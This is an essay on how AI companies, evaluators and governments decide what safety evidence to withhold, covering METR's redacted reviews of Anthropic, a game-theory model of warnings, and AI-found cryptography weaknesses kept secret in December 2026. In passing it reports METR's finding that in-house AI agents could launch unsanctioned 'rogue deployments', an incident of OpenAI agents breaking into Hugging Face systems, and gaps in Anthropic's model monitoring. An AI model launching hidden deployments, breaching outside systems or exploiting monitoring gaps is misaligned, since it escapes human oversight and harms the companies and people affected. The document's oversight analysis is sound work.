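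The principle also fits poorly with information hazards. NSDD-189 rests on the assumption that the government will classify the few results too dangerous to share and that scientists will publish the rest. It offers little guidance to a university team that discovers an unclassified but worrying method and wants to withhold it. The exemption depends on an intention to publish, so a team that permanently gives up that intention could bring its result under the export rules. If the method is on a controlled list, the team might then need a licence to discuss it with a foreign colleague at the same university, a requirement it could have avoided by posting the method online.

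### Canada restricts partners

Canada tries to protect sensitive research mainly by controlling who takes part. Its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern took effect in May 2024 and applies to grants from the main federal research agencies. The agencies reject an application if the project aims to advance a listed technology and any researcher on the project is affiliated with, or receives support from, an organisation on a second list. The government chose those organisations, which include universities and institutes in China, Iran and Russia, because of their links to military or state security bodies. The listed technologies include machine learning, so the policy could cover a project to develop a new training method for safer models, but would not cover one that only used an existing model to study something else.

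The policy does not restrict publication. Suppose a professor in Montreal and a colleague who also holds a post at a listed university apply for funding to develop a way of detecting deception in language models. The agencies would reject the application. If the professor reapplied without the colleague, the agencies could fund the same project, and their open-access rules would encourage the professor to make the paper free to everyone, including the staff of the listed university.

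The policy has some logic, because people who work on a project learn about failed attempts, unwritten tricks and unpublished data that readers of the final paper do not. But it does not protect against results that are dangerous to publish. Canada leaves the decision whether to publish them to the researchers, their universities and the general law.

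## 2025 and 2026: outside evaluators and redacted findings

An outside evaluator sees evidence that an AI company won't publish, and in return gives the company some say over what goes into its report. The public gets an outside opinion but has to take part of it on trust. METR, a non-profit evaluator, states the terms of this arrangement in its reports, and its reviews of Anthropic show how much those terms can vary.

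The company's power over an evaluator comes mainly from access. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies let it use their models for free (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. A company that dislikes a report therefore can't reduce METR's budget much, but it can refuse the next review.

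In return for access, evaluators have to keep companies' information secret. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by codename. Companies have some reason to worry about leaks, because earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models. They later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

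### Checking what a company leaves out

In its first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR also checked the company's redactions. In October 2025 Anthropic argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", the risk that they would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, METR (2026) again compared the unredacted and public versions of a report, this time for the model Claude Opus 4.6.

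This check works only if the company marks what it has removed, so a company can avoid it by summarising evidence instead of publishing it with redactions. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and found no specific redactions to comment on. But the report relied heavily on tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had summarised without publishing. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

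METR negotiated broader terms for a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and gave METR private information about how it used and monitored them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report that no company had the right to approve. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

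METR disclosed the concessions it had made. Any company could leave the pilot without METR reporting it, provided the company left before approving the use of its information. METR could object to a redaction, but it set a relatively high bar for doing so, and it told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant.

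A reader of the summary replied, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in early 2026, when a company could decline with little embarrassment. It became less true in the autumn, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised to let evaluators in. METR's most damaging concession seems to be letting companies leave the pilot silently. A careful author might drop a weak claim anyway, but readers could not tell whether a fifth company had joined, disliked the draft and left.

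### A veto that Anthropic did not use

In October 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's latest risk report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The terms were much worse for METR than in the pilot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It did neither. METR made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented, but changed no conclusions.

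In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also said that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made it think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

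Jurkovic and colleagues thus told readers which way the hidden evidence pointed. Anyone who had relied on the public report should now trust the monitoring less, though they still can't tell how much less, or whether Anthropic has since fixed the problem. Anthropic could have blocked the criticism, which makes it easier to believe than praise would have been under the same veto. Outsiders can't know whether METR wrote more gently because of the veto.

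Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitoring system misses would help anyone trying to evade it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, said the company could not share everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. The company had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees', and METR would publish the results. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), said the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their risk analysis. METR had agreed to the October review before this announcement, under the older terms.

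### The redactions of November 2026

Anthropic withheld far more from METR's next report, although METR had better terms. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and interviews with researchers, though it could decline individual requests. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

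METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out who controlled what:

- **Evidence.** Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so it had the last word on which facts appeared.
- **Conclusions.** METR controlled these, and said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.
- **Notice.** METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without giving away the content.

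Anthropic used its right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep out confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI development is dangerous, such details are an information hazard, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace in September. They would also help Anthropic's competitors just before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave both reasons when he defended the redactions, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

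The remaining evidence is much weaker than the conclusion. It consists mainly of Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. In METR's main analysis, the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. From this analysis alone, a reader could reasonably suspect that little had changed. METR was more confident because of information it had seen but could not share, and it said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

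Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complained that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI R&D from continuing to accelerate. Readers learned that METR saw no clear bottleneck, but not which possible bottlenecks it had considered. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

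Even so, METR's access revealed that Anthropic was less certain about the speed-up from AI than its own publication had suggested. As Brinsa recounts, the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one of the leading measures implied 1.97. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

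Six weeks earlier, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity had argued for a much higher standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) said that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had judged hard scientific questions correctly. If evaluators published only verdicts, nobody could tell good evaluators from those that were too friendly to the companies.

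Cotra's example was METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the language software company. METR described its methods but withheld its code and the instructions it gave AI models. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could, which could not be said of the November report.

Cotra also wanted companies to learn from one another through these reports, because competitors find it socially and legally hard to share details in private. Anthropic wanted to keep its competitors from learning how it speeds up its research. In principle, an evaluator could meet both aims by publishing how a company monitors its models and withholding how it trains them. This would not work for measurements of research speed, because the best evidence for those is about training.

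### From no mention to a detailed report

METR's experience shows that a company's formal powers are a poor guide to how much it will withhold. Anthropic could have suppressed the entire October review but left it intact, and it removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment. The subject matter probably explains the difference, since the October review drew only on a risk report, while the November assessment drew on 11 weeks of sensitive data. The terms of a review still matter because they determine what readers can conclude from missing material.

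Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, examine these terms for assessments in which evaluators work inside a company, usually at its offices. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks looking for holes in Anthropic's monitoring and found several. Charnock and colleagues list four levels of disclosure, which leave readers in very different positions:

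| What the public gets | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| No information about the review | Nothing, because the company may have had a good review, a bad one or none |
| A statement that the review took place | The company let someone in, and somebody chose not to release the findings |
| A summary report | The evaluator's verdict, but not whether the evidence supports it |
| A detailed report | The verdict and the reasons for it, except where redactions hide them |

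Readers can learn a lot from a bare statement that a review took place, even when the findings are withheld. Suppose evaluators review 20 of 100 models and reach unfavourable verdicts on six. The developers publish the 14 favourable reports and block the others. If their contracts let them block the findings but not the fact of the review, readers see six models with a review and no result, and can guess why. If the developers can also hide the reviews, those six models look the same as the 80 that nobody reviewed. A reader who picks one of these 86 models at random has only a 7% chance of picking one that failed its review.

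The guess would be less reliable in practice, because some developers would block favourable reports to protect trade secrets. A summary report removes most of this doubt, but readers then depend on the evaluator's competence and independence. They can judge both partly from the evaluator's record, such as whether it has published conclusions a company disliked.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information under a narrowly defined right. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so that the developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and would say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. In November, METR could already say whether redactions were material, but the redaction right was not narrow, because it covered "any non-public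 information", which includes nearly everything an evaluator goes inside a company to see.

A narrower right would need someone to settle disputes about what counts as sensitive. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to a company's board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if that failed. They point out that nuclear power and banking already have on-site inspectors. Those examples support giving evaluators access more than they support letting them publish. Bank examiners in the United States keep their detailed findings confidential, but they work for regulators who can order a bank to change. METR can't order a company to change, so its main way to influence one is to publish.

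### When a warning helps a rival

Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the details could speed up competitors. A warning without details might also speed them up, because they could take it as a sign that the sender is ahead. Ding (2026) uses game theory to work out when that should happen in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

The game has two players, a laboratory and a rival. It proceeds in this order:

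1. The laboratory privately learns whether its research is advanced, whether a test has found solid evidence of a dangerous capability, and how much it would cost to prepare a warning.
2. If it has the evidence, it either publishes a warning or stays silent. Without evidence it can only stay silent.
3. Outside defenders respond to a warning, for example by fixing vulnerable software. The rival sees whether there was a warning, and either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

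The warning proves that the danger is real, but the rival still has to guess how advanced the laboratory is. Confirmed danger makes rushing less attractive, because the rival would also suffer in an accident. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the rival is falling behind and could gain by catching up.

Suppose a warning is worth b to a laboratory, the rival accelerates after a warning with probability x, and the laboratory then loses K. The laboratory will warn if the cost of preparing the warning is below b − Kx. K is larger for advanced laboratories because their lead is more valuable, so they warn less often whenever x is above zero.

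Suppose 100 tests have found the danger, 60 of them at advanced laboratories. A warning is worth 4 to any laboratory, but preparing one makes the laboratory lose an amount between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2. The rival gains 4 by accelerating against an advanced laboratory and loses 4 by accelerating against a less advanced one, so it benefits on average only when more than half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories.

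If the rival never reacted, every laboratory with a cost below 4 would warn, so 24 advanced laboratories and 16 others would do so. Sixty per cent of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would do better to accelerate. If it always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would gain nothing from warning, even before subtracting the cost. Only eight laboratories would warn, none of them advanced, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

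In the stable outcome, the rival accelerates after half of the warnings. Advanced laboratories then warn if their cost is below 2, and the others warn if theirs is below 3. Each group issues 12 warnings, so the rival has no reason to change its behaviour. Among laboratories that found the danger, 80% of the advanced ones and 70% of the others say nothing.

In this model, rewarding warnings can also make the rival accelerate more often. If a subsidy raises the value of a warning from 4 to 5, the number of warnings rises from 24 to 30, but the rival now accelerates after 62.5% of them, so the expected number of accelerations rises from 12 to nearly 19. Advanced laboratories still send half of the warnings, so an official who checked only the number and source of the warnings would think the subsidy had worked.

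A confidential channel can make the rival react less often to public warnings. Suppose laboratories can warn a small group of defenders privately, and a third of the 12 advanced laboratories do so instead of warning publicly. Only eight of the 20 remaining public warnings then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival no longer gains by accelerating. As the rival accelerates less, public warnings become safer to send, and some advanced laboratories return to them. Ding finds that advanced laboratories end up sending the same share of public warnings as before, but the rival reacts to far fewer of them. The drawback is that defenders outside the group can't act on the private warnings.

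Ding shows that voluntary warnings always reduce the expected risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory warns only when this protection outweighs the extra danger from a faster rival. Outside rewards remove the guarantee, because a laboratory may warn for the money. A subsidy reduces accidents only if laboratories would themselves lose little from one, and even then it should have a limit.

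The model also applies to outside evaluators, who can publish findings that a laboratory would withhold. If an evaluator published all 100 findings in the example, the rival would accelerate every time, because 60 per cent of them would come from advanced laboratories. But if the value of 4 comes entirely from preventing accidents, each warning must reduce the risk at least twice as much as each acceleration raises it. If the protection from one warning counts as one unit, publishing everything would reduce the risk by at least 50 units, while the 24 voluntary warnings reduce it by at most 24. The laboratories would lose their leads, and they might respond by testing less for danger, which the calculation ignores.

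These results assume that the rival can still catch up and that advanced laboratories lose more when rivals try to do so. If the laboratory's lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would no longer have this reason to stay silent. The example's figure of exactly half also assumes that all rivals are alike. If rivals varied, a subsidy would draw in a somewhat larger share of advanced laboratories, though the rivals' reactions would still limit the increase.

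Real warnings usually reveal more than Ding's do. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software, it also published summaries of the model's test results, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone. METR's November report revealed even more because its main finding was about progress. Any competitor could read that Anthropic had become faster, even though redactions could hide how.

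Little is known about whether such news changes what competitors do. Ding concedes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's April announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule. One clearer case did not involve a safety warning. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough by someone else.

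## Late 2026: withheld cryptography results and proposals for accountable decisions

In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they were withholding some mathematical results. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI posted a joint statement on 5 December saying that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

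The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Defenders could therefore replace the older systems while the methods stayed secret. Both companies brought forward their own replacement work from several years away to the first half of 2027.

### How the public found out

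*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks between the Trump administration and the laboratories took place in the summer, and that Google had also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged operators of national security systems to change their encryption faster. It said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use, according to *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (PBS News, 2026).

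On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to upgrade. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, shares in security companies rose, and a US official said that people did not need to hoard food.

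The companies and the government were practising tiered disclosure. Officials received the findings, some internet infrastructure companies received a briefing, and everyone else received a warning and instructions. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been "briefed on something" but could not yet give all the details.

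Anyone using this procedure must decide who belongs in each tier, what those people may pass on, and when the next tier will learn more. The procedure works best when people can act on a warning without knowing the secret. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old kind, but to decide how quickly to do so and how much other work to postpone, it needs to know how serious the problem is. In December the public tier was told both to act quickly and not to worry, and had no way to judge which message mattered more.

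On 30 November, Anthropic had published other cryptography results that its models had found, which outside cryptographers judged to be of no practical use to an attacker. The company seems to have decided what to withhold based on whether a result endangered systems that people rely on today. That test is sensible, but outsiders can see only the results that Anthropic judged safe to publish.

### The reported request to pause

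On 3 December the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026) noted the next day, in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. VandeHei then reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had agreed.

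The companies' joint statement announced no pause and did not mention a request for one. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to if the agency asked for the work to move to a small team and does not consider that a pause.

A pause in research is a much stronger measure than withholding papers. If researchers keep working but publish nothing, their results still exist on the company's computers, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal them. Withholding papers does little to prevent that. The fear of theft is a reason for much better security or for a pause, which would leave no new results to steal.

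The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. She welcomes closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to prepare. But she argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave less reason for trust. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories.

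Her point about containment looks strong, since two companies had just found weaknesses separately. They may have been unusually well placed, but a third group with similar models could plausibly follow. Her point about trust depends on which research continues. Once everyone has decided to abandon an old system, further attacks on it mainly produce more material to steal. Attacks on its replacement are far more useful, because the world is about to depend on it and designers can still change it. A pause limited to the old systems would therefore lose much less than the general pause the New York Times described.

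Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses. Her arguments can be judged without relying on her neutrality.

### The review scheme of about 1980

The NSA had faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when university researchers began to produce cryptography good enough to worry it. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its members' publications might break arms export rules. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests. Bobby Inman, the agency's director, then asked for talks with academics.

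The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group. Most members came from universities and professional societies, and the NSA's chief lawyer also took part. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial of the following procedure:

1. An author who had written a paper on cryptography could send it to the NSA before publishing it.
2. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delay it wanted.
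3. An author who disagreed could go to an advisory committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
4. The author would make the final decision. Nobody had to submit a paper or follow the advice.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that no good case existed for restraining research outside the government. Some researchers did submit papers during the 1980s, and the agency objected to few of them. But the practice faded as academic cryptography grew, with its own conferences and journals.

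In one late case, the scheme failed both to protect a researcher's freedom to publish and to keep his paper secret. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, complied, though the scheme was voluntary. Then one of the paper's reviewers passed a copy to an activist, who put it online.

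The December 2026 arrangement resembles Merkle's case more than the 1981 scheme as written. A few companies hold the results and need the government's goodwill. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company in that position may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. The 1981 scheme at least had published rules and a committee that could disagree with the agency. If the companies and the government have anything similar now, they have not published it.

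The disagreements in the two cases were also different. In 1981 academics wanted to publish and the agency wanted them to wait. In 2026 both companies agreed that they should withhold their methods, so the reported dispute was about whether to continue the research, a question that a committee reviewing finished papers would not have considered.

### Navaie's panel, log and review date

Three proposals from 2026 would make decisions to withhold research easier to check. The most detailed is the code of conduct in Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). It specifies who must take part in a review and what they must write down, whereas the Partnership on AI's 2021 recommendations left each organisation to design its own review.

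The code has four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, publish with redactions, share sensitive material with approved outsiders, or delay release while announcing that the material exists and explaining why they are withholding it. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep manufacturing methods private but publish their trial plans and data on side effects.

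Any restriction needs a panel of at least three people, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may use its own safety team as the expert if the knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named outside reviewer for important safety claims. For claims that justify releasing a model, it needs a standing committee that keeps minutes. The panel must set out who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, which level of disclosure applies, and when someone will reconsider the restriction. If any part is missing, the panel has a reason to refuse the restriction. This reverses the default at MIRI, Conjecture and Apollo, where people had to justify opening up a project.

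Each restriction has a public log entry that gives its level, the type of material, the review date and the names of the panel members who signed. Anyone may challenge the restriction, the panel's independence, or a failure to lift it after the review date. A new panel then decides, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the original decision. A challenger who cannot see the material will often have little to base an argument on, so the review date probably matters more than the appeal.

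Navaie does not set a voting rule. If the panel had to be unanimous, one doubtful member could block a justified restriction. The code also doesn't specify who appoints the members. A company could choose a sympathetic outsider, although that person's name would be public.

The procedure would take staff time and make restricted results less secret. If an organisation restricted 20 results a year, and each took three people two days, panels would take up 120 working days. That would be a small burden for a large company but a noticeable one for a charity with ten staff. Navaie accepts that a laboratory that adopted the code alone would be at a disadvantage to its competitors, and suggests that conferences, funders and regulators require it. Each panel would also show a dangerous result to at least one more person, who might leak it, as happened when Merkle's paper got out through a reviewer.

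### Ten papers and no outside checks

Navaie's argument for the code rests partly on a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth. Only one met the test for transparency, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to disprove its main claim.

The 95% confidence interval for that last figure runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent checking can't be common in the field. But the interval accounts only for sampling error and is valid only if the ten papers are typical. Navaie was also the only person who judged them, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. A study of at least 30 papers with two readers is under way.

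The measure also has a bias that a larger sample would not remove. Other teams usually replicate a result after it is published and report the replication in their own papers, so a reader who looks only for checks cited in the original paper will miss it. The pilot is better evidence that authors rarely arrange outside checks before publishing than that nobody checks their work.

Navaie also scored eight well-known papers, including the 2017 paper on RLHF, from 0 to 2 on each part of the code. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but in the accompanying table two of the four groups average 1 and another averages 0.75. A score of 1 can mean strong internal checks with no outside replication, so the figures still suggest a shortage of independent verification, but a smaller one than Navaie implies.

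### The code applied to the cryptography findings

Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic had both adopted Navaie's code before their models found the weaknesses. Each company would then have taken these steps:

1. It would have classified the finding. Tests of an unreleased model help a company decide whether to release it, so the strictest rules would probably apply, including a standing committee with minutes.
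2. The committee would have met with a named outside cryptographer present. In the real case the companies consulted officials, but they have not said who made the decision. The code reserves no seat for the government, which would have wanted one.
3. The committee would have described the danger and the available remedies. It would almost certainly have approved sharing the findings with the government and a few infrastructure companies, and delaying publication of the methods. This is roughly what happened.
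4. It would have set a review date. Mid-2027 is an obvious choice, because both companies expect to have replaced their own systems by then.
5. It would have published a log entry at once.

The review date would have been an improvement, because the joint statement gives no date for reconsidering whether to publish the companies' methods, but it would not have guaranteed publication. Other organisations may be slower to upgrade, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. New encryption does not protect messages that someone has already copied, so publishing the methods could remain harmful for years after everyone had upgraded. The committee might postpone release several times, but it would have to do so publicly, and its members would have to sign each decision.

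The code's log entry requirement fits this case badly. Navaie argues that a company can reveal the existence of a restriction without defeating its purpose, but here the existence of the findings was itself sensitive. An entry in the summer that listed "cryptography" as the type of material would have shown competitors and foreign governments where to look, months before American officials were ready to advise anyone. Georgy Flyorov drew a similar conclusion in 1942 just from missing physics papers. A vaguer entry, such as "mathematical results", would have given less away, but the public would have learned almost nothing from it. None of the code's four levels allows a company to keep the existence of a finding secret, even for a few weeks.

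Publishing the entry after a short delay would solve most of this problem, provided that someone outside the company held a dated copy. Wasil and colleagues' encrypted archive could hold that copy. An entry published after 2 December, when the NSA revealed that the findings existed, would have disclosed very little more.

The code would not have settled the reported dispute over a pause, because it covers what researchers disclose and not which research they do. A committee also could not overrule the government if officials had legal power to keep the findings secret. With the code in force, the methods would still have been secret in December, but the public would have had some names, a date and a way to object.

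### Limiting what a secret test can prove

In a May 2026 proposal, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues discuss claims that researchers make about evidence they withhold. They point out that readers can normally rerun an ordinary image-recognition test. But when a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it rarely publishes the testing method or explains what counted as dangerous. As a result, some of the most important claims come with the least evidence.

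Under the proposal, NeurIPS would ask authors to list every claim that a highly capable model is safe enough, adequately protected or fit for release. For each claim they would request one of three tiers:

| Tier | What the authors share | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Test questions, code, scoring rules and model version, with enough detail to rerun the test | A full empirical claim |
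| Controlled | The sensitive material, privately, with a confidential panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for the redactions | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | The claim, and why even a confidential check is impossible | Background only, not that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

Authors would have a reason to choose the most open tier they safely could, since a paper that depended mainly on a restricted claim would not qualify as an empirical safety paper. Ordinary reviewers would check the requested tier, and the confidential panel could decide that material was not sensitive enough to stay private. An author whose requested tier was refused could weaken the claim or publish elsewhere. The conference would need a panel it could trust with dangerous material and secure places for the panel to work. Authors would also have more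 to prepare for every submission.

The proposal has a sensible answer to authors who say their evidence is too dangerous to show anyone, which is that they may be right, but readers still have no reason to believe the conclusion. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would be closer to the controlled tier than the restricted one, because METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

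Anyone making a false safety claim could avoid the rule by not submitting a paper. Companies announce most of their safety claims in reports on their own websites, which NeurIPS does not control. For example, the companies said that the cryptography findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" without giving evidence that a reader could check, although government agencies had said much the same. In a conference paper, they would have had either to let a confidential panel examine the basis for that statement or to present it only as background. The proposal would have more effect if regulators or large customers refused to rely on safety claims that had not met the same standard.

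### Publishing totals and sharing the details

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, offers a simpler approach. It publishes the totals for the benchmark it released in October 2026 and gives the details to approved readers. Because this tiered disclosure is a general rule, nobody has to convene a panel for each result.

Publishing totals lets the public compare systems without revealing which questions get past their safeguards, but totals can hide the difference that matters most. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 100 of 5,000 questions, a failure rate of 2%. One model's failures are spread evenly over ten subjects, while 90 of the other's concern a single type of weapon. An approved reader would see at once which model was more worrying, but the public couldn't tell from the totals.

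MLCommons has to decide who counts as an approved reader, and its members include companies that build AI models. A researcher it turned away, or a developer who disputed a score, would first have to persuade MLCommons. An appeal to people outside the consortium would be more convincing, especially if the researcher had criticised one of its members. Checking applicants and keeping the questions secret cost money, but one rule can cover thousands of test results, so each decision is much cheaper than under Navaie's code.

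This approach suits repeated tests better than a single discovery. Nobody could have reduced the cryptography findings to a harmless total. But if an independent body had published regular scores for models' general skill in cryptography, banks and other users might have seen the danger growing before December and started to upgrade earlier. A sudden rise in the scores would also have alerted attackers, though they would have learned less from it than from a paper.

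Approved readers' freedom to speak matters as much as their access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's separate report on misalignment, it could tell the public that the withheld examples made the company's monitoring look weaker. Approved readers of a benchmark could similarly warn the public that one model's failures are concentrated in a dangerous subject without revealing the questions, but if they aren't allowed to say so, the public sees only the total scores.
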